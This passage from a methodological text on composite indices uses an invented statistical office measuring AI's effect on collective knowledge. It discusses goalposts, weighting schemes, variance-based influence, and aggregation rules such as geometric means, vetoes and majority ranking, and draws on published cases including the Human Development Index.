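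Builders usually either cap extreme values or take logarithms, which shrink large differences at the top. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, capped values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With logarithms, the country with 6 posts scores 0.28 instead of 0.04. Adeleke and colleagues decided in advance to adjust an indicator only if its skewness was above 2 and its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the extremes are, was above 3.5. None of the 15 indicators they checked met both conditions.

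A trimming rule fixed in advance is better than a decision made after seeing the scores, but it can still remove the effects the index is meant to measure. If one country has 100 false posts per thousand because somebody flooded it with AI-made stories before an election, that value is accurate, and trimming it would hide the clearest sign of AI's effect. An office should first find out why a value is extreme, and trim it only if the cause is an error or something unrelated to the concept.

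### When more stops being better

Min-max scaling is linear, so it treats each extra point as worth as much as the last, which is implausible for some indicators. The HDI uses the logarithm of income because an additional dollar does less to expand what people can do when they are already rich. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give an income range of $100 to $75,000. On that logarithmic scale, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 0.105 to the income score, while a rise from $50,000 to $51,000 adds 0.003.

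Trust in the news may need to be scored differently, because people can trust the news too much as well as too little. An office could cap the score, so that trust above some level adds nothing, or let the score fall after a peak. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe the second option, an inverted-U scale, and give the example of gender gaps, where deviation from parity in either direction is undesirable. UNDP applies the same principle when it groups countries by how far the ratio of women's to men's human development is from 1.

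This is how three scales would score different levels of trust, if the office put the cap and the peak at 50 percent:

| Share who trust most news (%) | 40 | 46 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0 to 100 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Capped at 50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peak at 50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A rise in trust from 60 to 80 percent is a large gain on the straight-line scale, no change on the capped scale and a large loss on the peaked one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that the choice of curve needs to be justified by either evidence or an explicit value judgement. It is hard to see what evidence would justify putting the peak for trust at 50 rather than 65, since the right level surely depends on how reliable the news is.

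The office could try to build that in by scoring trust highest when it equals Q, the share of reading that is reliable. In the example, the gap between T and Q shrinks from 30 points to 12, which would count as a big improvement. But two thirds of that comes from the fall in Q, so trust would fit the news better mainly because the news people read had got worse. Trust discernment, which compares trust in reliable and unreliable outlets, addresses the problem more directly than any curve.

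Caps and floors also don't stop an ordinary average from offsetting a failure on one indicator with a high score on another. An office might decide that a country where less than half of reading is reliable has failed, and set Q to 0 below 50, but a high score for trust can still make up for that 0.

### Choosing the goalposts

A builder can take goalposts from a target, from history or from what is feasible.

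A target is a value that a society ought to reach, such as 80 percent of reading from reliable sources. It gives the score a clear meaning, since 1 means the country has reached the target. But somebody has to set it, and there is no agreed target for collective knowledge. People may accept that everyone should be able to read, but they won't agree on how warmly a citizen should feel towards the opposing party. A government that sets its own targets can also choose ones it is about to meet.

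A historical range uses the lowest and highest values on record. It is based on real data, but the record may be short or come from one unusual country. If the office used the American party gaps of 1978 and 2020 (27.4 and 56.3 degrees) as its goalposts, the ten-degree fall in P would add 0.35 to the normalized value, against 0.10 on the 0–100 scale. If the office had only its own two years of data, every indicator would go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The index would double from 0.333 to 0.667 because two indicators improved and one got worse, and a one-point fall in Q would count as much as a twelve-point fall. Past values are also a poor guide to the extremes that a new technology might cause.

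A feasible range covers what a country could plausibly reach. UNDP's "natural zeros" partly follow this approach. UNDP sets the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure, and the minimum for schooling at 0 because societies can exist without formal education. Its maximum of 15 for adults' average years of schooling was a projection for 2025, and the highest figure in its latest table is Germany's 14.3. But setting a feasible range requires a forecast, and few people would trust a forecast of how far AI could change the quality of what people read.

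For an index of AI's effects, a feasible range drawn from many countries seems the least bad option, provided that it leaves room beyond anything yet observed. The office should choose the range before it sees the new data, and publish both its reasons and the width at which its conclusion would reverse. Suppose P and T have 50-point ranges, and experts propose ranges for Q between 30 and 60 points wide. The threshold of 37.5 points would fall among their proposals, so the office could not honestly report either an improvement or a decline.

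## Choosing weights

The goalposts partly determine how much each indicator counts, and the weights determine the rest. In a weighted average, the weights set the rate at which a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. Most people instead read a weight as a measure of importance, so that 33 percent for trust means that trust is a third of what matters.

### Weights as exchange rates

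When a raw indicator rises by one unit, the score rises by the indicator's weight divided by the distance between its goalposts. The number of points of trust that make up for one lost point of reliable reading is therefore:

(weight of Q / range of Q) ÷ (weight of T / range of T)

In economics, the marginal rate of substitution is how much one indicator must rise to keep the score unchanged when another falls by one unit. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, derive it for a wide family of indices and show that it depends on how the indicators are normalized as well as on the weights.

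With equal weights and 0–100 scales, a one-point gain in trust (T) offsets a one-point loss in reliable reading (Q). The narrower goalposts put Q on a 30-point range and T on a 50-point range, so it takes 50/30 = 1.67 points of T to offset one point of Q. To offset the 12-point fall in Q, trust would have to rise by 12 points in the first index and by 20 in the second.

Equal weighting is therefore a value judgement. The first formula treats a point of trust and a point of reliable reading as equal in value, though nobody at the statistical office has argued that they are. The OECD warns that equal weighting does not mean "no weights", and that it can hide the lack of any evidence for the weights.

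The office can calculate the weight on Q at which its conclusion changes. Suppose it gives Q a weight w and splits the rest equally between P and T. On the 0–100 scales, the index changes by −0.12w + 0.16(1 − w)/2 between 2022 and 2026, which is zero when w is 40 percent. With the narrower goalposts, the change is −0.40w + 0.32(1 − w)/2, which is zero when w is about 29 percent.

| Weight on Q | Change in index, 0–100 scales | Change in index, narrower goalposts |
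|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.030 | +0.020 |
| 33% (equal weights) | +0.013 | −0.027 |
| 40% | 0.000 | −0.064 |
| 50% | −0.020 | −0.120 |

A change of goalposts alone could reverse the result because equal weights fall between the two break-even points. The break-even weight for Q also depends on how the remaining weight is split. On the 0–100 scales, it is 45 percent if all the remaining weight goes to polarization and 33 percent if it all goes to trust.

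### Equal weights

Equal weights are simple and look neutral, but they give more influence to subjects with more indicators. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of 166 equally weighted indicators, 57 of which concern the environment, so the environment gets 34 percent of the weight. The index's builders defend equal weights on the grounds that the goals are indivisible and that unequal weights would introduce subjective bias, but choosing how many indicators to include on each subject is also a subjective decision.

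The statistical office could change its result this way without changing the formula. If it added a second indicator of information quality, such as the share of posts that are true, and weighted all four indicators equally, quality would have half the total weight. If the new indicator fell as much as Q did, the index would fall by 0.020 on the 0–100 scales.

The OECD cautions against cutting the weights of overlapping indicators on the basis of correlations alone. For example, in an index of how ready companies were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These might be two measures of one thing, or two steps in adopting the technology that each deserve full weight, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which.

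### Asking experts or the public

In budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages their answers. The method is quick and easy to explain. The OECD finds that it works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts become inconsistent with more. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever seems most urgent. An expert alarmed by AI-made news stories might give Q 60 points while governments neglect the problem and 30 once they have dealt with it.

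A deeper fault is that the experts rate how important each indicator is, but the formula uses their ratings as exchange rates between indicators. Suppose the experts give Q an average of 40 points and T an average of 30. One point of reliable reading is worth 1.33 points of trust on the 0–100 scales, and 2.22 with the narrower goalposts. Experts who did not know the goalposts cannot have intended either rate.

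In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the indicators two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9. Because each pair is rated separately, the builder can check the ratings for contradictions, but the experts are still rating importance. The OECD tried several methods on its worked example, the Technology Achievement Index. The analytic hierarchy process gave university enrolment 25 percent of the weight, compared with 12.5 percent under equal weighting, and moved South Korea from fifth place to second. Budget allocation put South Korea fourth, while Finland came first under every method.

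Polls of the public have similar problems. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are about an issue, because most people find it hard to divide 100 points among several indicators. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* reports that people rate the dimensions of life directly for the OECD's Better Life Index. The paper also notes that any single set of weights will be controversial, because importance varies from person to person.

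Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, comes closest to measuring the trade-offs that weights should reflect. Respondents choose between whole scenarios, and the builder infers the trade-offs from their choices. For example, the office could describe one country where 70 percent of reading is reliable and 40 percent of people trust the news, and another where the figures are 60 and 55 percent. Someone who finds the two equally good would accept 10 fewer points of reliable reading for 15 more points of trust, or 1.5 points of trust per point of reliable reading. The office can convert that rate into weights for any goalposts. However, the method needs a large sample, the answers depend on how the pollster frames the scenarios, and the builder has to assume a mathematical form for people's preferences beforehand. Respondents would also need to know how a ten-point fall in reliable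 reading affects a society, which even researchers don't know.

### Letting the data choose

Principal component analysis sets weights without asking anyone's opinion. It finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries and uses the coefficients as weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that these weights reflect how much the indicators vary, when the builder of an index wants to know how much they matter. In their test with ten fictitious countries, the two environmental indicators tended to be worse where the three social ones were better. Principal component analysis gave the environmental indicators negative weights, and a country with the worst possible environmental scores ranked first.

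The same could happen to an index of collective knowledge. If trust in the news tended to rise in the years when reliable reading fell, Q might get a negative weight, and worse reading would then raise the score. The method would also fail if the indicators were unrelated, because it needs correlations to produce weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues accept the method within one subject whose indicators ought to move together, such as several ratings of the same news outlets.

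Data envelopment analysis gives each country the weights that make its score as high as possible, provided that no country would score above 1 with those weights. Index builders call this the "benefit of the doubt". It is politically attractive because no government can complain that its weights are unfair, since no other permitted weights would give it a higher score. But the method can give little or no weight to whatever a country does badly. In a test of ten countries by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, the country with the worst life expectancy, education and income tied for first place because it had the best environmental scores.

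The statistical office would learn nothing about its trend from this method. If it treated 2022 and 2026 as two countries, the best weights would put everything on Q for 2022 and everything on P for 2026, so both years would score 1. Builders can limit how far the weights vary, but then somebody has to choose the limits. Adding a new year of data can also change the scores of earlier years.

Decancq and Lugo raise a more general objection to both methods. Following David Hume, they argue that facts about how indicators are distributed cannot by themselves show how much each one should count.

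### Deriving weights from welfare

Indicators such as a country's trust in its newspapers have no market price, so the builder of an index can't weight them by price, as gross domestic product does, and has to estimate how much each one contributes to people's welfare.

Weights can be derived by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, regressing their answers on the indicators, and using the coefficients as weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that the coefficients show statistical association, which may have little to do with what ought to count. For example, people who trust the news may well be more content whether or not the news is accurate, and misplaced trust would then raise the index. The Joint Research Centre adds that people in the same circumstances may report different satisfaction because they read the scale differently or have got used to their situation.

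The other way is to build an economic model of how people use information and calculate how much welfare they lose when each indicator gets worse. The proposed Information Pollution Index, which a later section examines, takes this route. Each weight then has a clear meaning, the harm done by a change in its indicator, and anyone can dispute the assumptions behind it. But the weights' accuracy depends on the model. In the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the damage from a given change depends on how close the shared stock of knowledge is to its critical level, which fixed weights can't represent.

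### Whose weights should count

The OECD says specialists should weight the indicators within a subject, such as several measures of how reliable the news is. But it regards ordinary voters as the "experts" on weighting the subjects against one another, because that choice is political. Specialists in collective knowledge may also have a stake in the choice. A panel of journalists, scientists and fact-checkers, for example, would be deciding how much public trust in their own professions should count.

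Voters disagree about the weights, often along party lines. Suppose one group of voters in the invented country believes a society can't function unless people trust its institutions, and another believes the institutions haven't yet earned that trust. The office asks both groups for weights and applies them to the 0–100 scales.

| | Q | P | T | Change in index, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
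| First group | 30% | 20% | 50% | +0.014 |
| Second group | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.036 |
| Average of the two | 45% | 25% | 30% | −0.011 |

The average declines only because the groups count equally. If the office weighted them by size, the index would rise once the first group made up more than 72 percent of the population. A swing in public opinion could then turn a past decline into an improvement. Some voters might think more trust in the news is harmful, and no positive weight on T can represent their view.

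Decancq and Lugo describe a choice between weights taken from data, which have no moral basis, and weights taken from somebody's values, which impose those values on people who don't share them. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual judgements into a collective one can meet a certain set of reasonable criteria.

They consider it less risky to accept a wide range of weights and report only the conclusions that hold throughout. Many comparisons will then have no answer. In one example they cite, 134 of 329 American metropolitan areas could rank first for quality of life, depending on the weights. The office's two groups would get no answer either, since their weights lead to opposite conclusions. That seems the right outcome for a government that wants the index to settle a dispute between those same groups. If the office still needs one set of weights, it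 should collect them before it sees the trend and keep them fixed, so that changes in the score come from the indicators.

### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Even weights that everybody accepts may not produce the index that people expect. Paruolo and colleagues examine how much each input influences the differences in the final scores, and they measure this with the main effect. It is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one input were held fixed:

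main effect of xᵢ = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

E[S | xᵢ] is the average score of the countries, or years, that share a given value of xᵢ. If this average rises in a straight line with xᵢ, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the score and xᵢ.

One paper gives the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. Suppose the three are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1. Each contributes its weight squared times its variance, so the variance of the index is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications account for 7/9 of it, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper's preprint prints 1/63 for the last two, but the shares of uncorrelated inputs must add up to 1.) Although the dean promised to give the three equal importance, the ranking depends mainly on publications.

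If the dean standardizes all three to a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlations with the index are 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two. They add up to more than 1 because correlated inputs share some of their influence. Publications now count for about a third as much as teaching.

Both problems could affect an index of collective knowledge. Trust in the news can jump after a scandal or an election, while ratings of news outlets change slowly. If the year-to-year variance of trust were seven times that of each of the other two indicators, and the three were uncorrelated, the trust survey would account for 78 percent of the variance in the index. A chart labelled "collective knowledge" would then mostly show how people felt about the news that year. If trust and polarization also tended to improve together in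 calm political years, the outlet ratings would have even less influence on the index.

Some of the movement in a survey is sampling error. If the office asked a random sample of 1,000 people each year, the six-point rise in trust would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Divided by three, that margin is 0.014 on the index, slightly more than the entire 0.013 rise the press officer announced.

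### What six published indices show

Paruolo and colleagues compared weights with main effects in six indices. They gave each index a discrepancy figure, which is 0 when the main effects are in the same proportions as the weights. In the 2009 HDI, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income (11 percent against 33) but 96 percent of its main effect (0.81 against 0.84). The gap between those two ratios, 0.63, was the largest for any indicator, so it is the index's discrepancy figure.

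| Index | Weights (%) | Main effects (%) | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2010 | 33 each | 84 to 90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 20 each | 50 to 76 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking 2008 | 10 to 20 | 65 to 88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking 2008 | 5 to 40 | 12 to 81 | 0.42 |
| HDI 2009 | 11 to 33 | 78 to 84 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 14 to 29 | 4 to 64 | 0.91 |

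In the 2009 HDI, the four indicators were so closely correlated that they produced similar country rankings. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Times Higher Education ranking measured teaching by the ratio of teachers to students and gave that ratio twice the weight of employers' opinions. But the ratio alone explained 21 percent of the variance in overall scores, while employers' opinions alone explained 54 percent.

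The Sustainable Society Index had the opposite problem from the HDI because some of its five parts were negatively correlated. Two parts, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", had equal weights of two sevenths, but their main effects were 64 percent and 6 percent.

Adjusting an index's weights cannot always give its indicators their stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do so for five of the indices, leaving out the 2010 HDI because it needed no adjustment. For four of the five, some of the weights would have to be negative, so no set of non-negative weights would work.

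When indicators are correlated, nonnegative weights can't always give each one the influence the builder wants. Suppose two indicators have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and the builder wants the second to have a tenth of the first's influence, measured by squared correlation with the index. Even if the second indicator's weight is 0, so that the index consists of the first alone, the second's squared correlation with the index is 0.8² = 0.64, compared with 1 for the first. Any positive weight raises the second's influence further.

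### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy Paruolo and colleagues propose is to stop describing weights as importance and to publish the main effects next to them. This takes little work, but it only informs readers and doesn't change the index itself. An office with a few years of data would struggle to estimate main effects for one country. It would probably have to use data from many countries, and indicators may be related differently across countries than within one country over time.

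A builder can also give less weight to indicators that vary more. For inputs with variances of 7, 1 and 1, weights in inverse proportion to the standard deviations are 16, 42 and 42 percent. If trust were the input with a variance of 7, these weights would shrink the office's rise on the 0–100 scales from 0.013 to 0.001. They would also make a point of reliable reading worth 2.6 points of trust, only because trust varies more. This method corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations. If the problem is sampling error, a larger survey or an average over several surveys would reduce it without changing the indicators' relative weights.

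*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) splits each indicator's main effect on the index into a part that comes from the indicator itself and a part that comes from its correlation with other indicators. If nearly all of the effect comes from correlation, changing the indicator's weight will barely change its influence. The paper also uses a computer search to find the weights that bring each indicator's influence closest to its stated importance.

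Adjusted weights can be hard to defend in public, however. Paruolo and colleagues found positive weights that worked only for the Sustainable Society Index. To give "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" equal influence, the builder would have to weight them at 16 and 41 percent. A gain on the second would then be worth more than twice as much as the same gain on the first, which contradicts the claim that they matter equally. The right weights also depend on the data, so they may need to change every year, which would make scores from different years impossible to compare.

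An office tracking one country should usually put getting the exchange rates between indicators right ahead of giving each indicator equal influence on the score. An indicator that hardly changes should have little effect on the trend, however important it is. If the quality of what people read stays the same for five years, its contribution to the score should stay flat too. Low influence becomes a problem when the other indicators move because of noise, or when the office has told the public that all three drive the score equally.

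Paruolo and colleagues also suggest keeping components separate when they show important trade-offs. Becker and colleagues likewise see negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite the conclusion that indicators like those in the Sustainable Society Index belong on a scoreboard. If reliable reading and trust kept moving in opposite directions in the invented country, this advice would rule out combining them. The last proposal is to replace the weighted average with a rule under which weights do represent importance. Such a rule limits how far a gain on one indicator can make up for a loss on another.

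## Deciding whether gains may offset losses

In the statistical office's index, growing trust in the news helped offset the decline in what people read. A weighted average always allows such offsets, at rates that the weights and goalposts fix in advance. Other rules require a larger gain to offset the same loss, or allow no offsets at all.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues sort the rules into three classes. Under full compensation, a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another at a constant rate, however low the second has already fallen. Under partial compensation, a gain can still offset a loss, but the gain needed to offset each further point of loss grows as the weaker indicator falls. Under no compensation, the weakest indicator caps the score, however much the others improve.

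### One formula with an adjustable exponent

The generalized mean covers all three classes:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The x's are the normalized indicators, the w's are weights that add up to 1, and p is a number the builder chooses. With p = 1 the formula is the weighted arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the indicators instead of adding them. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest indicator.

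When a rise in indicator k offsets a small fall in indicator j, the marginal rate of substitution is:

(wⱼ/wₖ) × (xₖ/xⱼ)^(1−p)

When p is 1, the second factor is always 1, so the rate depends only on the weights. When p is below 1, the rate rises as xⱼ falls.

In another invented pair of countries, Country A scores 0.50 on each of the three measures: trust, low polarization and information quality. Country B scores 0.90 on trust, 0.55 on low polarization and 0.15 on information quality, so its people strongly trust news that is mostly bad. The index weights all three measures equally.

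| Rule | p | Country A | Country B | Rise in trust that offsets a small fall in B's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | equal to the fall |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 6 times the fall |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 36 times the fall |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.500 | 0.150 | no rise is enough |

Country B scores higher than Country A on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other three. The two countries tie when p is about 0.68, so a builder who chose 0.75 would rank B first and one who chose 0.5 would rank A first, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

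The aggregation rule also affects which improvements raise a country's score most. If B raises its quality score from 0.15 to 0.20, its geometric mean rises by 0.042. If it raises trust from 0.90 to 0.95, the geometric mean rises by only 0.008. Under the arithmetic mean, either step adds 0.017, so a government that wants a better score will take whichever is cheaper. Raising trust through a publicity campaign for the national broadcaster probably costs less than raising quality through better reporting.

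### Why the invented country still improves

The office's index rose while reliable reading fell by 12 points. Using a geometric mean, which seems like the natural fix, makes the reported improvement larger on the 0–100 scales.

| Rule | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.533 | 0.547 | +0.013 |
| Geometric mean | 0.519 | 0.543 | +0.024 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.506 | 0.539 | +0.033 |
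| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.460 | +0.060 |

All the rules with p below 1 penalize imbalance, and the country became more balanced. Its normalized scores ranged from 0.40 for trust to 0.70 for quality in 2022, and from 0.46 to 0.60 in 2026. These rules give extra weight to low scores, but the loss fell on the strongest dimension. An office that switched to the geometric mean because it was worried about reliable reading would therefore report a better result than under its old rule.

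Penalty methods have the same weakness. The Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which Italian official statistics use, rescales each indicator to a range of 70 to 130, takes the average and subtracts a penalty equal to the variance of the country's indicators divided by their mean. It ranks country A (100) above country B (98.7), as the geometric mean does. The index for the office's country rises from 101.5 to 102.7.

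### Floors and vetoes

The office could set a floor for reliable reading, so that a country where less than 60 percent of reading is reliable gets the lowest possible score, whatever its other indicators show. The 2026 score would then be 0, because Q stood at 58. The floor has to apply to the final score, not only to Q. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise giving a country that fails the lowest score rather than leaving it out of the ranking, because a government that preferred to be left out might fail on purpose.

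The result now depends on where the floor is. With a floor of 55 instead of 60, the index would show the same improvement as before. Q also has a margin of error, so the score of a country near the floor could go from 0 to over 0.5 and back without any real change.

A veto based on how far an indicator has fallen avoids that dependence on a level. Some versions of ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare alternatives in pairs, work this way. They rate 2026 as better than 2022 if enough of the weight favours 2026 and no indicator has worsened by more than a set amount. If the office set that amount at 10 points, the 12-point fall in Q would prevent 2026 from being rated better, even though two thirds of the weight favours it. Only a third of the weight favours 2022, so the office would have to report that neither year was better overall. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official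 composite index that uses ELECTRE, perhaps because few agencies want to publish an index that may give no answer. A veto can also miss a slow decline. If Q fell by 3 points every year, no yearly comparison would trigger the veto, so the office would also need to compare each year with a fixed base year.

Choosing the floor is harder for collective knowledge than for health or the climate. Medical research can help to set a minimum for nutrition, but no comparable research identifies the share of reliable reading below which a society stops functioning. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues contains a critical level that would be a principled floor, but it applies to the stock of general knowledge, which none of the office's indicators measures. Nobody knows where that level lies in a real country, either.

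The people who might set the floor also have a stake in where it is set. A government would prefer a floor it is unlikely to fall below. Outlets with poor ratings would dispute the list behind Q, and a floor would give them more reason to, because reclassifying a few large outlets could decide whether the country fails. A parliament has a better claim than a panel of media experts to decide what counts as failure, if it votes before the data arrive. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing each threshold together with the result calculated without it.

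### Where zero lies

With a geometric mean, whether the index rises or falls depends on each indicator's lower goalpost, the raw value that counts as 0. The width of the range has no effect, because changing it multiplies both years' scores by the same factor, whereas with a weighted average and fixed goalposts only the width matters. The table keeps P and T on their 0–100 scales and moves only the goalposts for Q.

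| Goalposts for Q | Arithmetic mean, 2022 to 2026 | Geometric mean, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0.533 to 0.547 (rise) | 0.519 to 0.543 (rise) |
| 20 and 80 | 0.578 to 0.564 (fall) | 0.550 to 0.559 (rise) |
| 40 and 100 | 0.467 to 0.453 (fall) | 0.464 to 0.436 (fall) |

The last two ranges are both 60 points wide, and the arithmetic mean falls by the same amount on each, but the geometric mean rises on one and falls on the other. The geometric mean falls whenever the lower goalpost for Q is above about 26, so the office would have to justify choosing 20 or 30 percent as the worst case.

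The geometric mean also becomes more sensitive to a component as its normalized value approaches zero. Suppose the office uses the narrower goalposts from before, with Q ranging from 50 to 80, and P and T stay at their 2026 values. A fall in Q from 70 to 58 lowers the geometric mean by 0.156. A fall from 51 to 50 lowers it by 0.218, to zero, and no improvement in trust or polarization can then raise it. Builders can prevent this by setting a minimum for every normalized value, but the score then depends on the minimum they choose. With Q at 50, a minimum of 0.01 gives an index of 0.146, and a minimum of 0.05 gives 0.250.

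*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) identifies which averages lead to the same conclusion regardless of the units chosen. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* uses Dutch pollution data to show how units can change the result. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. If phosphorus is measured in a unit one tenth as large, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and this mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in both cases.

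The general results, for indices that respond to every indicator, depend on what the builder could change without misdescribing the data:

| What the builder may change | Example | Averages whose verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| the unit and the zero of each indicator separately | temperatures | none |
| the zero of each indicator separately, but the unit only for all at once | several temperatures, all in Celsius or all in Fahrenheit | weighted arithmetic mean |
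| the unit of each indicator separately, with fixed zeros | masses of different pollutants | weighted geometric mean |
| the unit only for all indicators at once, with fixed zeros | masses that all use the same unit | any generalized mean |

Welsch adds that no meaningful index can combine a temperature with a pollutant load, as some water-quality indices try to do. An office would face the same problem if it combined Q, which has a true zero, with an average answer on a trust scale from 1 to 5, which has none. Fixed goalposts address this by stipulating a unit and a zero for each indicator, but the choice is still arbitrary, and Welsch doubts that any choice of such values can avoid this.

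### The Human Development Index changes its average

The best-documented switch from one average to another was in the Human Development Index (HDI). In 2010, UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the index's three parts with the geometric mean, so that a country could no longer make up for poor health with income at a constant rate. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated the value that the new formula implied for a longer life.

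In an index that contains both income and life expectancy, the marginal rate of substitution between them is the extra income per person that keeps the score unchanged when life expectancy falls by one year. For the poorest country, Zimbabwe, the 2010 formula gave $0.51, less than 0.3 percent of average income. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The figure was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest income was 460 times the lowest.

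The cause is the position of zero again. Because the HDI uses the logarithm of income, the geometric mean values a year of life at

income × ln(income / lowest income) / (life expectancy − lowest life expectancy)

where "lowest" means the lower goalpost. As income approaches its goalpost, the logarithm approaches 0 and takes the value of a year with it. The arithmetic mean has no such term. Here are both valuations for three invented countries, with the goalposts that UNDP uses now:

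| Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 50 | $11.20 | $0.35 |
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,092 | $5,179 |

The geometric mean worked as UNDP intended, giving more weight to gains in a country's weakest dimension. In the poorest countries that was income, so gains in income there counted for more and gains in other dimensions for less. In all but eight of 169 countries, the switch to this formula lowered the value the index placed on an extra year of life. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) reports that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

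Francisco Rodríguez, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that such trade-offs are irrelevant to the HDI and that it is "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports this defence and answers that Rodríguez had also criticized the old index for its constant trade-offs. If trade-offs are a reason to reject the old formula, it is also fair to judge the new one by them.

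The reply has some force if people only use the HDI to compare countries, since nobody then exchanges a year of life for 51 cents. Better trade-offs also don't guarantee a better ranking. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the HDI with the kind of index Ravallion proposed instead, and finds that the alternative has more sensible trade-offs but the HDI has more sensible rankings. It traces both faults to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without either fault.

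An index meant to inform AI policy can't use Rodríguez's defence, because governments would use it to decide which losses to accept for which gains. The office would have to publish its exchange rates for each year. With the narrower goalposts and a geometric mean, a point of reliable reading was worth 1 point of trust in 2022 and 3.25 points in 2026. If Q fell to 51, a point of reliable reading would be worth 26 points of trust.

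### Ranking by majority

Some rules use only the order of the countries on each indicator, so weights can represent importance, as Paruolo and colleagues wanted. The Handbook describes one such procedure, developed by Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo. For every pair of countries, the builder adds up the weights of the indicators on which the first does better, plus half the weight of any indicator on which they tie. The final ranking is the one with the most total weight supporting its ordering of the pairs. The method needs no normalization, so it avoids the problem of choosing goalposts. *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (Munda and Nardo, 2009) presents rules of this kind as a defensible way to rank countries.

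With three indicators, however, this method does little to help the office. The year 2026 beats 2022 on two of the three, and would still win if Q had fallen by 50 points instead of 12. Country B likewise beats country A, even if B's quality score drops to zero. The method doesn't let a large gain make up for a loss, but it also ignores the size of the loss. The weights don't reflect importance either. As long as each is below 50 percent, any two indicators form a majority, so an indicator weighted at 2 percent affects the result as much as either of two weighted at 49 percent. An indicator weighted above 50 percent determines the result alone.

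Majorities can also run in circles. Suppose the office continues its series:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: reading from reliable sources (%) | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| P: gap in feeling between parties (degrees, higher is worse) | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| T: people who trust most news (%) | 46 | 42 | 44 |

Two of the three indicators improve from 2026 to 2027, and two improve from 2027 to 2028, so the office announces progress twice. But 2028 is worse than 2026 on two of the three, so the comparisons form a circle. Welsch gives a similar example with three pollutants. When the weights are unequal or there are more indicators, picking the ranking with the most support usually breaks the circle. Here, with equal weights, three rankings tie. According to the OECD, circles become more likely as the number of countries and indicators grows, and the number of possible rankings grows too. Ten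 countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. This method also gives only an order, so the office could no longer say how much anything had changed.

Even so, the choice between these rules can change a country's rank considerably. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, using equal weights under each rule. South Korea came fifth on the arithmetic mean, ninth under the majority rule and sixteenth on the geometric mean. Its sixteenth place is probably due to its very low scores for royalties and internet use. Under the same three rules, in that order, Belgium came fourteenth, seventeenth and ninth, and Finland came first, third and second.

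### Seventeen methods on ten fictitious countries

In their July 2026 review, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using 17 methods to rank their ten fictitious countries. One country had the worst environmental scores and another had the worst social scores. They measured how closely each ranking matched the arithmetic mean's ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical.

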